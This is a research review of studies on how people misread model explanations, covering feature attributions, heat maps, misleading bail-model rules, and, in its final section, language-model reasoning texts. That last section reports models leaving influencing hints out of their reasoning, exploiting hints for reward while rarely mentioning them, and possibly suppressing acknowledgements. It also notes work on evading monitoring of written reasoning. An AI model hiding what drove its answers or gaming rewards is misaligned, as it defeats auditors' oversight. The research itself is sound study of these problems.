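Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 for statements that the explanation settled and 67 for statements that it didn't, while their accuracy fell from 64% to about 27%. This suggests they had only a weak sense that the second kind was harder. For the importance chart, their confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds.

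For all four explanations, when the explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When the answer was missing, people who wrongly said "true" or "false" were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell. This reversal was statistically significant for the importance chart and the model itself, but not for the other two.

Deferring to whoever sounds most certain would work well for settling a team's disagreements about questions that a chart can answer, but on other questions it would favour the people who hadn't noticed the chart's limits.

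Some of the reversal may be an artefact of how people use the confidence scale. A participant who answers "cannot infer" and rates her confidence at 50 may be unsure whether the chart settles the question, or may just be repeating that she doesn't know. The study can't distinguish the two. But its least confident participants chose "cannot infer" hardly more often than average (1.95 times compared with 1.9), so people didn't choose it only because they felt unsure. The 2024 satisficing experiment also linked more accurate answers with lower confidence, although it had no "cannot infer" option.

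### What happens when people have to use their understanding

This kind of overconfidence is common well outside machine learning. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then to explain how these worked. People consistently lowered their ratings afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have since found it in people's understanding of bicycles, voting and mental disorders. It's stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as how to bake a cake.

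One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system think they know how the parts work together. Another is that people seldom practise explaining complicated things, so they rarely find out that they can't. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) argue in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that SHAP values encourage the first mistake. A SHAP chart names every feature and gives it a number, but doesn't show how the features interact.

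The study tested this with an imaginary platform on which private lenders choose among loan requests. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 requests, in which each cell's shading showed how far that feature raised or lowered the prediction from an average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could call up 16 new requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. The attributions were all local, meaning that each explained a single prediction, but participants had to work out how the model behaved in general.

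The participants were 40 people from a university mailing list, who took part in a video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers with degrees. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features and 7 meant they also understood the exact effects and possible interactions.

| After this stage | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
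|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values.

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted the model's output for a borrower by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their wrong answers were also closer to the truth than guesses would have been, so they had learned something. But both groups got only about a third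 of the questions right, which gave them little reason to rate their understanding above the middle of the scale.

People lowered their ratings after learning their test results, but not after simply taking the test. This is worrying for audits because auditors don't usually get a marked test of their view of a model. Writing out an explanation can prompt some doubt even if nobody marks it, but it did so only in the moderated group, where 48% of people lowered their ratings at that stage. Among the online workers, 25% did, and the drop was not significant.

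The SHAP values probably caused less of this overconfidence than the study's title suggests. The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations, after no more than five minutes with a table of predictions. Seeing the SHAP values added only 0.42 to a rating that was already too high. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have been just as surprised by their results without them. The test was also hard, and people fairly often lower their opinion of themselves after a bad mark. The drop in the moderated group's ratings after writing is better evidence of an illusion, because those people had received no feedback.

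Spending more time on an explanation may not be enough to prevent misreading. Moderated participants explored the SHAP values for nearly ten minutes, while online participants spent less than four. The moderated group made smaller errors but averaged only 0.2 more correct answers out of eight. The groups also differed in other ways, including their age and how the researchers recruited them, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

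Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show some of the assumptions behind the low scores. One decided that credit history affected the predictions in the same way whatever the other features were, then found a borrower for whom it didn't. Others remembered fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that a feature must always push the prediction in one direction, so that each additional dependent would have the same kind of effect. When they found counterexamples, they concluded that the model was "illogical". An auditor who reasoned this way might report a fault in the model when her own assumption was wrong.

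### Charts with random numbers

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested what correct explanations contribute by giving some people meaningless ones instead. Each of 796 workers on the website Mechanical Turk compared ten pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and picked the one they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the model trained there was more accurate.

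Workers saw a bar chart of the most important features for each model. Some workers' charts showed SHAP values, others showed the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), and the rest showed random numbers. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Chart | 19 features in the data | 27 features in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
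| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With random charts, people should have been right half the time, but with 27 features they were right 60% of the time. The screen also showed each model's error on the price of one listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers chose the model with the smaller error, although the instructions warned against simply doing that. Anyone who always chose this way would have been right in five out of ten pairs with 19 features and six out of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the results for random charts. Without the random charts, an experimenter might have attributed the 60% to the explanations.

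Only SHAP charts with 27 features clearly beat the random charts, and the ridge charts did much worse than random ones on the same data. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because some pairs of models were easier to tell apart than others. With SHAP and 27 features, the two models' accuracy scores on the test were 0.65 and 0.29. With ridge and 19 features, they were 0.448 and 0.440, so one model was hardly better than the other. This doesn't fully explain the results, because workers who saw SHAP charts with 19 features did poorly even though those models also differed a good deal. The listing people saw mattered more than almost any other factor in the analysis, and there were only ten listings.

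Workers in this experiment could choose wrongly without misreading a chart, because feature importance doesn't show how accurate a model is. To judge accuracy, as Chen and colleagues' argument implies, they had to add their own knowledge, for example that the number of bedrooms should affect the price more than the age of the host's account. So the study is evidence about how much importance charts help lay people with a question the charts alone can't answer, and in most conditions they helped very little.

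### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used the charts that come with a generalised additive model (GAM), five used SHAP, and all had a printed tutorial. Before training the models, the researchers had altered the data to create problems that data scientists often meet at work.

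| Problem | How it came up | Identified by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The researchers asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 |
| Debugging from a few cases | They asked for improvements, based on explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Missing values | An age of 38 replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
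| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in ranges such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

The problem with ages shows how someone can misread a correct chart. The altered data made the model's predictions jump at age 38, and a faithful chart would show the jump. A reader who assumes the data are sound would naturally conclude that 38-year-olds earn unusually well. Only four people realised that something was wrong with the data. Similarly, when two columns both record education, a model can rely partly on each, so each looks less important than education is to the model. Three people noticed this.

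Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 data scientists. They report that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with the tutorials. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available, or simply because they produced charts. Neither is a good reason to believe a particular conclusion, though both are easy assumptions to make about popular software.

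Participants also leaned towards deploying the model after noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. Those explanations were wrong, so this isn't a case of misreading a correct one. But it suggests that some participants weren't checking the charts against anything, in which case a correct chart wouldn't have helped them much either. Such habits may not change the outcome of an audit, because a person may misdescribe a chart and still reach the right verdict.

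### What expertise corrects

The more experienced data scientists were less inclined to favour deployment after seeing the nonsensical explanations, perhaps because they had a better idea of what a plausible model of income looks like.

The observed sessions suggest that professional knowledge helps more with some problems than others. Nearly everyone doubted that a model from 1994 would work today, and most could suggest ways to improve it. Data scientists can answer both questions largely from general experience. On the four problems they had to spot in a chart or in the data, they succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%). The wording of the questions may explain some of this difference. The researchers asked directly whether old data would be a problem, but for the missing ages they asked only about the relationship between age and income. The percentages are also rough, since they come from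 11 people and two different tools.

Wang and colleagues' review of business research covers a larger sample of trained readers. Papers in leading journals less often treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world, which suggests that expertise or strict reviewing reduces this mistake but does not eliminate it.

In the 2023 study, lay participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics got 2.74 of the four statements about displayed information right on average, compared with 2.46 for everyone else. For missing information, neither this background nor knowledge of machine learning made a significant difference. More education helped, but each additional level added only about 0.17 of a correct statement. Together, all the personal characteristics the researchers recorded explained just 7% of the variation in how well participants noticed missing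 information.

Skill with graphs didn't help either. People who scored higher on a graph-reading test did slightly worse on what the explanations displayed and about the same on what was missing. Xuan and colleagues also report that people who had taken part in earlier studies of explanations understood more of what they saw than people who hadn't, but the two groups' average scores were practically the same (2.50 and 2.51 out of four).

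These comparisons involved online workers with varying amounts of training, few of whom had probably used SHAP in a job, so the results don't show how professional auditors would do. Lay people recognised about a quarter of the gaps. The data scientists were never offered "cannot infer" as an answer, so we can't tell from these studies whether they would have recognised more.

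## Do mistaken assumptions cause auditors to miss faults or approve bad models?

Misreading a chart harms an audit only if it changes the verdict. To measure how often auditors reach the wrong verdict, researchers need models with known faults, so they usually plant the faults themselves. Their experiments show that people do approve bad models because of assumptions they bring to an explanation. In some cases, though, the explanation contained so little information about the fault that an auditor with better assumptions could only have concluded that she couldn't tell whether the model was faulty.

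### "If the model used it, the explanation would show it"

Suppose a hospital's network recognises pneumonia partly from a tag that one scanner prints in the corner of its X-rays. An auditor who suspects the tag can collect images that have it and check whether the heat maps highlight that corner. An auditor who doesn't suspect it can only look through the maps for anything odd. Both assume that the heat maps would reveal the fault, but the second auditor relies on this assumption much more.

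Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied auditors who don't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution; concept activation, which measures how much a concept the user names, such as stripes, affects the predictions; and a ranking of training cases by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

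Concept activation can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. An auditor given a list of influential training images still has to work out what they have in common. A heat map can highlight the background of a photograph, but it can't show whether the model is responding to the blur or the trees.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attributions highlighted an artefact the model didn't rely on, much as Clark and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the watermark in networks trained without one. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose one model in ten relies on a tag, and the maps highlight the tag for 90% of the models that rely on it and 80% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, an auditor who trusted the maps would fail 9 faulty ones and 72 sound ones, so only one in nine of the models she failed would be faulty.

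An earlier paper from Adebayo's group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), seems more encouraging. It tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug, and most could detect a spurious correlation in the training data but not mislabelled training examples, according to a peer review published by NeurIPS (2020). The two papers are compatible, because researchers who have planted a fault know where on the attribution map to look for it.

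The 2020 paper also reports a study in which 54 people were asked to identify defective models. They relied mainly on the models' predictions, even when they were shown attributions. This is a sensible way to catch a model that makes visible mistakes, but not one like the horse classifier, which relied on a copyright tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic view of explanations and argues that some may be effective even for unknown faults. It proposes scoring explanation methods by how far their explanations diverge between models with and without a fault. A large divergence would mean that the explanations contain information about the fault. But an auditor usually has only one model, without a fault-free version to compare its explanations against.

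### "If race isn't listed, the model doesn't use it"

An auditor worried about discrimination knows what to look for, and would naturally check whether race appears in the explanation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this check on a model for bail decisions. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, and labeled those who fled or committed another crime "risky".

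Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 features in the data and asked which should and shouldn't count. (The paper calls the students domain experts. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest had some familiarity.) The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used one set of if-then rules for African American defendants and another for everyone else. For example, it classed an African American man who didn't pay rent as risky.

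Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations. The explanations were simpler or different sets of rules that nearly always gave the same labels as the model. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same label as the model | Would deploy |
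|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | listed | not listed | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | listed | listed | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | not listed | not listed | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | not listed | listed | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between these figures and the other two is much too large for that. Students' reasons also mostly concerned whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but evidently few students suspected that the model used something the explanation left out.

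The inference fails because features are correlated. Suppose a forbidden feature x₂ and a permitted feature x₁ have the same value for every real defendant, and the model classifies a defendant as risky if x₂ ≥ 0. An explanation that gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0 matches the model's predictions for all of them, although the model doesn't use x₁. Tests on real defendants therefore can't reveal that the explanation names the wrong feature.

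Features don't have to match perfectly for this to happen. Call an explanation or a model acceptable if it includes the features people want and leaves out the forbidden ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that there is an acceptable explanation whose rate of disagreement with the model is at most

a + 2b + c.

Here a is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model, and b is how often the best acceptable substitute for the model disagrees with it. The extra disagreement from requiring a simple explanation of that substitute to be acceptable too is c. If these are 1%, 2% and 1%, some explanation that never mentions race still matches at least 94% of the model's decisions. An auditor would therefore gain little protection by demanding a close match.

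The experiment also leaves unclear what the students were judging. Replacing the model with the rules in the most trusted explanation would give about 98% of defendants the same label as before. Yet only 9% of students accepted the model when they saw its own rules, while 88% accepted it when they saw the explanation's rules. The absence of race from a list of rules doesn't establish whether the model uses race or whether its decisions fall more heavily on one race. An auditor with access to the model could test the first by changing only a defendant's race, and the second by comparing the decisions for each racial group.

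### "The explanation was made in good faith"

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed some of their explanations to mislead, but told the students only that state-of-the-art machine learning had generated them, so the students had no particular reason to be suspicious. An auditor has a reason if the company whose model she is examining also supplies the explanations. Many different explanations can match a model's decisions about equally well, so the company can choose one that conceals a bias. An explanation can also conceal a bias unintentionally, when an ordinary method picks out a permitted feature that correlates with the forbidden one.

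The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey leaned towards deploying the model even when its explanations made no sense. The bail explanations would be harder to catch because they looked entirely reasonable.

Being able to ask questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more of the law students explore the bail model with an interactive tool, which could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six was willing to trust the model. If these students had been as trusting as the group with a 70% rate, the chance of at most one trusting it would have been about 1%, so the difference is probably real despite the tiny sample. However, the tool gave accurate answers, and a provider who controlled it could mislead the auditor again unless she could check the answers against the model itself.

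### "It matches what I know, so it is right"

The law students preferred an explanation that listed the features they thought should matter. Doctors may do something similar with heat maps. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. In one task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

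For each model, participants saw a heat map and a score from 0 to 1 for the explanation's faithfulness. The score was the share of slightly altered images for which the explanation gave the same or a similar output as the model. The researchers made up the maps and scores so that they could pair any map with any score. Each map highlighted either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, and each score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The trust scale ran from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised trust on average.

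| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, high score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, low score | 1.11 | 0 |
| High score instead of low, relevant area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High score instead of low, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The second row is the strongest evidence, because where the map pointed changed the doctors' trust by more than a quarter of the scale even though the explanation matched the model in only 5% of cases. An explanation that matches so rarely gives almost no information about the model, so where it points shouldn't affect trust. The effect doesn't depend on years of medical training. Students who had just learned to tell male monarch butterflies from females reacted in nearly the same way to maps of butterflies, with a difference of 1.05.

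Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. On the X-rays, where the students were the laypeople, no change in the explanation made a significant difference to them. Only one comparison, from the doctors' judgements of butterflies, clearly supports the claim. The paper also gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but its calculation (0.05 divided by 36 tests) comes to about 0.0014. The results for experts still pass the corrected threshold.

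The doctors had good reason to use their medical knowledge, since, as Chen and colleagues argue, an auditor needs it to judge whether a model makes mistakes. But a map can only show that a model's reasoning is sound if the map accurately describes that model, and most of the doctors seem not to have checked whether it did. The experiment can't show how many bad models they would have approved, because the models didn't exist and the researchers had told everyone that every model was 97% accurate.

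### Do people notice an unfair model?

For *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) trained a model on census data to recommend or refuse loans. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. In a series of surveys, 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, studied charts that explained the model's decisions. Everyone in a survey saw one type of chart for the same seven scenarios. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were identical except for sex, and the model approved only one of them.

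In each scenario, participants answered four yes-or-no questions about bias, such as whether the model was fair. They could score up to 28 points for perceiving bias across all scenarios. Average scores ranged from 10.5 for ceteris-paribus profiles (another name for ICE curves) to 15.0 for one type of SHAP chart. Even with that SHAP chart, only about half of participants' answers indicated bias, although the matched pair was nearly conclusive evidence of it.

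When the ceteris-paribus curves also showed the size and direction of each feature's contribution, people's comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, their perception of bias rose by 0.22, and their trust fell by 0.26. Across the six original charts, too, people who understood more trusted the model less, apparently because they noticed more bias. These results count against the worry that clear explanations simply make people more trusting.

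But the display could also affect verdicts without changing what people understood. In another experiment, the researchers compared two charts of the same unfair model, a simpler one and one with added curves that showed what the model would have predicted for different values. The curves lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations but hardly changed comprehension. That effect was nearly as large as the drop of 0.33 standard deviations from replacing the unfair model with one that approved men and women at similar rates.

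An effect of 0.33 is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a person who saw the unfair model would give a higher bias rating than a person who saw the fair one only about 59% of the time. Some participants also objected to the fair model simply because its features included sex and age. They made the reverse of the law students' assumption, since a feature can appear in a chart without making the outcomes unfair. A higher score for perceived bias therefore doesn't prove that people had become better at detecting bias.

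How participants expected the model to treat them mattered more than any of the charts. Those who thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, trusted it much more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and saw much less bias in it (by 0.98). These are correlations, so the influence may run partly the other way, with people who already trusted the model expecting it to treat them properly.

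### When explanations helped people find faults

The most favourable evidence comes from *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), in which Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues planted faults in a model that recognised ten species of bird. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model confused the yellow females with goldfinches.

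Eighteen practitioners with machine-learning experience each spent an hour with an interactive tool. It offered heat maps, descriptions of what the maps highlighted, and statistics on which features went with which species. It also had a table of the model's errors and notes on what an ornithologist would look for. Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. On average they found 3.5 faults along with suitable remedies, and the best found seven.

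Practitioners with access to several explanations were good at combining different kinds of evidence. Some spotted a suspicious feature in the overall statistics and then checked it against individual heat maps, while others started with the heat maps and then checked the statistics. These practitioners also tested their guesses more often than those the researchers had interviewed beforehand, most of whom skipped this step.

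It's hard to tell how much the explanations helped, because no group worked without them, and the table of errors and the photographs would have been useful on their own. The researchers also discussed four failures with every participant after letting them explore. The plots of the results leave out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two bugs, because their way of working didn't suit the tool.

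Practitioners generally didn't consider that the model might identify a species correctly for the wrong reason until the researchers prompted them. They started with the model's errors, as the 54 people in Adebayo's earlier study had done. Some found hidden faults by accident, when they noticed cacti or water highlighted in photographs that the model had classified correctly. The explanations in these cases contained evidence of the faults, but people hadn't looked for it because they assumed that a correct answer had a good reason behind it.

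This assumption also led some practitioners to blame features wrongly. They assumed that the features the maps highlighted in correctly classified photographs were relevant, and automatically blamed those highlighted in misclassified ones. They reconsidered after the researchers warned them. Few practitioners questioned the explanations themselves. Only two asked how the tool had computed the heat maps, and four doubted that the overall statistics were faithful to the model.

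*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation (2022)* has the comparison group that the Delft study lacks. It re-examined the missing-values fault that only four of Kaur and colleagues' eleven data scientists had identified, this time with Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw explanations from SHAP, LIME or a GAM. Those with SHAP or GAM explanations consistently did better than those with LIME explanations or predictions alone.

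The display may explain why the results differed from those of the earlier study. The researchers first ran simulations, using an algorithm in place of the human reader, to find out which explanations contained enough information to reveal the fault. Based on the results, they gave people scatter plots that summarised explanations for 1,000 cases at once. A fault that affects many cases in the same way is much easier to see in such a plot than in one applicant's bar chart. The right explanation can therefore help even inexperienced people find a planted fault, at least when someone has already worked out what to show them.

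### Real analysts and real transactions

Laboratory audits are simpler than real ones in ways that could make explanations look more useful than they are. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They repeated a study in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed credit-card orders for an online merchant. The earlier study had found that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

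The new study used the same analysts and the same merchant, but its task was closer to the analysts' real job. Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it did in reality, instead of 50%. Analysts could refer a doubtful order to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The researchers also measured lost revenue instead of just counting correct decisions. On their scale, approving a fraudulent $100 order cost $300, and declining a genuine one cost $80. Each condition had 500 orders, and two conditions used fake explanations. One named features at random, and the other named useless features, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

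| Information | Seconds per order | Correct | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Plus the model's risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Plus score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Plus score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10% |
| Plus score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Plus score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9% |
| Plus score and useless features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

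None of the real explanations significantly improved the analysts' decisions, and two of them made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts said they were sure of a decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and gave much lower ratings to the information they had, but their decisions were about as good with the fake explanations as with the real ones.

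The study included only three analysts, although they were all the merchant had for this work. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

The analysts were judging orders, so the results don't show whether explanations would have helped them audit the fraud model. But the same simplifications are common in experiments on auditing. A typical experiment uses a model that certainly has a fault and treats every mistake as equally bad. In a real audit, the model may well have no fault, approving a discriminatory model may do far more harm than delaying a sound one, and the auditor can usually ask for more evidence. The law students had to answer yes or no, though some might have preferred to ask about race first, as the six students with the interactive tool could.

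### Separating the reader's error from the explanation's

The experiments can't give a sensible overall figure for how much of the failure comes from auditors' assumptions, because the researchers chose which faults to plant and which explanations to show. In several experiments, though, the main cause is fairly clear. The explanations failed to reveal the blurred-background fault, so even an auditor with perfect assumptions would have missed it. In the bail study, the auditors' assumptions were mostly to blame. The rules that omitted race gave no information about whether the model used it, so a careful reader would have withheld approval. Leaving race and gender off the list raised approval from about 10% to between 70% and 88%, and nearly all of that rise comes from the false assumption that the model didn't use features missing from the list. The doctors' own assumptions also led them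 to trust nearly meaningless heat maps. The same is true of the Delft practitioners' neglect of hidden faults, since they could usually discuss these sensibly once someone had pointed them out.

Separating the two causes more generally requires several comparisons. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs used by LIME's inventors. In the first, people examine a model with a known bug, while a control group sees only its predictions. This shows whether the explanation changed people's verdicts. In the second, people choose between two models that perform about equally well on test data, only one of which has the bug. Including a sound model matters because an auditor who distrusts every model would seem skilful if tested only on faulty ones. Kaufman and colleagues' comparison of a fair and an unfair model served the same purpose.

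Neither design can show whether a failure was the reader's fault. Giving the same explanations to an algorithm trained to find the bug helps answer this. If the algorithm also fails, the explanations probably don't contain evidence of the bug. If it succeeds where people fail, the evidence was there and people didn't use it, though they may have been confused by the display rather than misled by an assumption.

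The most direct way to test an assumption is to keep the model and the explanation the same and change only what readers know about them. Researchers could repeat the bail study and tell half the students that the rules might leave out features the model uses. If approval then fell from 88% to around 10%, the assumption would account for almost all of the error. The researchers would also need to include a fair model, because the warning might make students reject that one too.

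## What do people wrongly assume when a language model's explanation is written in words?

An auditor who sees a SHAP chart for the first time has to learn what the bars mean, but she already knows how to read a paragraph, so she has less reason to ask how it was produced. Suppose the bank now uses a language model, which writes that it is refusing Alex a higher limit because he pays only 80% of his bills on time, which is too low. The auditor would naturally conclude that Alex's payment record caused the refusal, though the explanation alone doesn't establish this. She would probably also draw two other conclusions that don't follow from it: that nothing else caused the refusal, since the explanation gives no other reason, and that the model uses "too low" the way a loan officer would.

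Many recent language models, called reasoning models, write at length before they answer, and researchers call this text the model's reasoning or chain of thought. It makes answers more accurate. Unlike a justification requested afterwards, it can affect the answer, because the model processes its earlier words as it produces later ones. It also reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers can easily fill gaps by imagining a mind, as Jacovi and colleagues expect them to do.

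### Which steps did the model use?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text matter to what comes next. They gave 15 primary-school maths problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and split each reasoning text into sentences. Then they deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. If its meaning clearly changed, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They turned off randomness in the models' word choice, so only the deletion could have caused the change.

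Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a reasoning text up to a target sentence and chose which of four marked earlier sentences the target depended on. Only one of the four was correct, and participants also saw how the target would have begun without the correct sentence. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%.

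One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally trace this to an earlier sentence with the same distance. But deleting that sentence made no real difference, perhaps because the model could still find the distance in the problem itself. The target depended instead on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

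People's errors followed a pattern. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, and these popular choices were right only about 40% of the time. Participants were right 20.9% of the time on Qwen-3's texts, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's. This suggests that readers share an idea of how reasoning flows, and that this idea fits some models better than others. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors, since participants earned bonuses for high scores and spent almost a minute on a typical question, and those who took longer did no better. Technical training and experience with AI made no significant difference.

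The test is stricter than most audits, though, because it counts any change in the meaning of the target sentence, even one that an auditor wouldn't care about. For example, in a problem about a dance class, deleting the key sentence made the model work out a quarter of 16 with decimals instead of dividing by 4. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the influence of any fact stated twice, because the other copy remains. So the study shows that people are bad at tracing how one sentence influences another, but they may be better at judging which facts about Alex led to his refusal.

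Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' written reasoning affects their answers by cutting the reasoning short or putting mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The text should matter more on difficult tasks, since a model can work through only so many steps without writing anything down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to evade monitoring on tasks that required written reasoning. But it also finds that correct answers often come with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. An auditor could therefore be right that the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer and still learn a faulty derivation from it.

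### What the text leaves out

If the reasoning about Alex doesn't mention his age, an auditor may conclude that the model ignored it. The law students in the bail study made the same inference about race when a list of rules left it out.

Researchers test whether a model's written explanation mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention the hint.

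In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models would acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

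Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. These rates are mostly higher than the 2025 ones, but they don't establish that models have improved, because the models are different and the rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

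The less often a model acknowledges the hints it uses, the less an auditor can learn from an explanation that doesn't mention one. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model used a hint, and knows that it never mentions hints it didn't use. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint lowers that chance to about 2% if the model acknowledges 90% of the hints it uses, but only to 13% if it acknowledges 40%.

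An auditor can't look up how often her model acknowledges what influenced its answer, because the rate also depends on the influence. In Young's tests, models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the auditor cares about age, she would need to know how often the model mentions age when age affects its answer.

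It also matters which text she reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports almost no cases in which only the answer acknowledges the hint. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, though answers may omit the hint because they are shorter. Users may also see only a summary of the reasoning, as in the Claude and ChatGPT examples in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), and a summary could easily drop the sentence an auditor needs.

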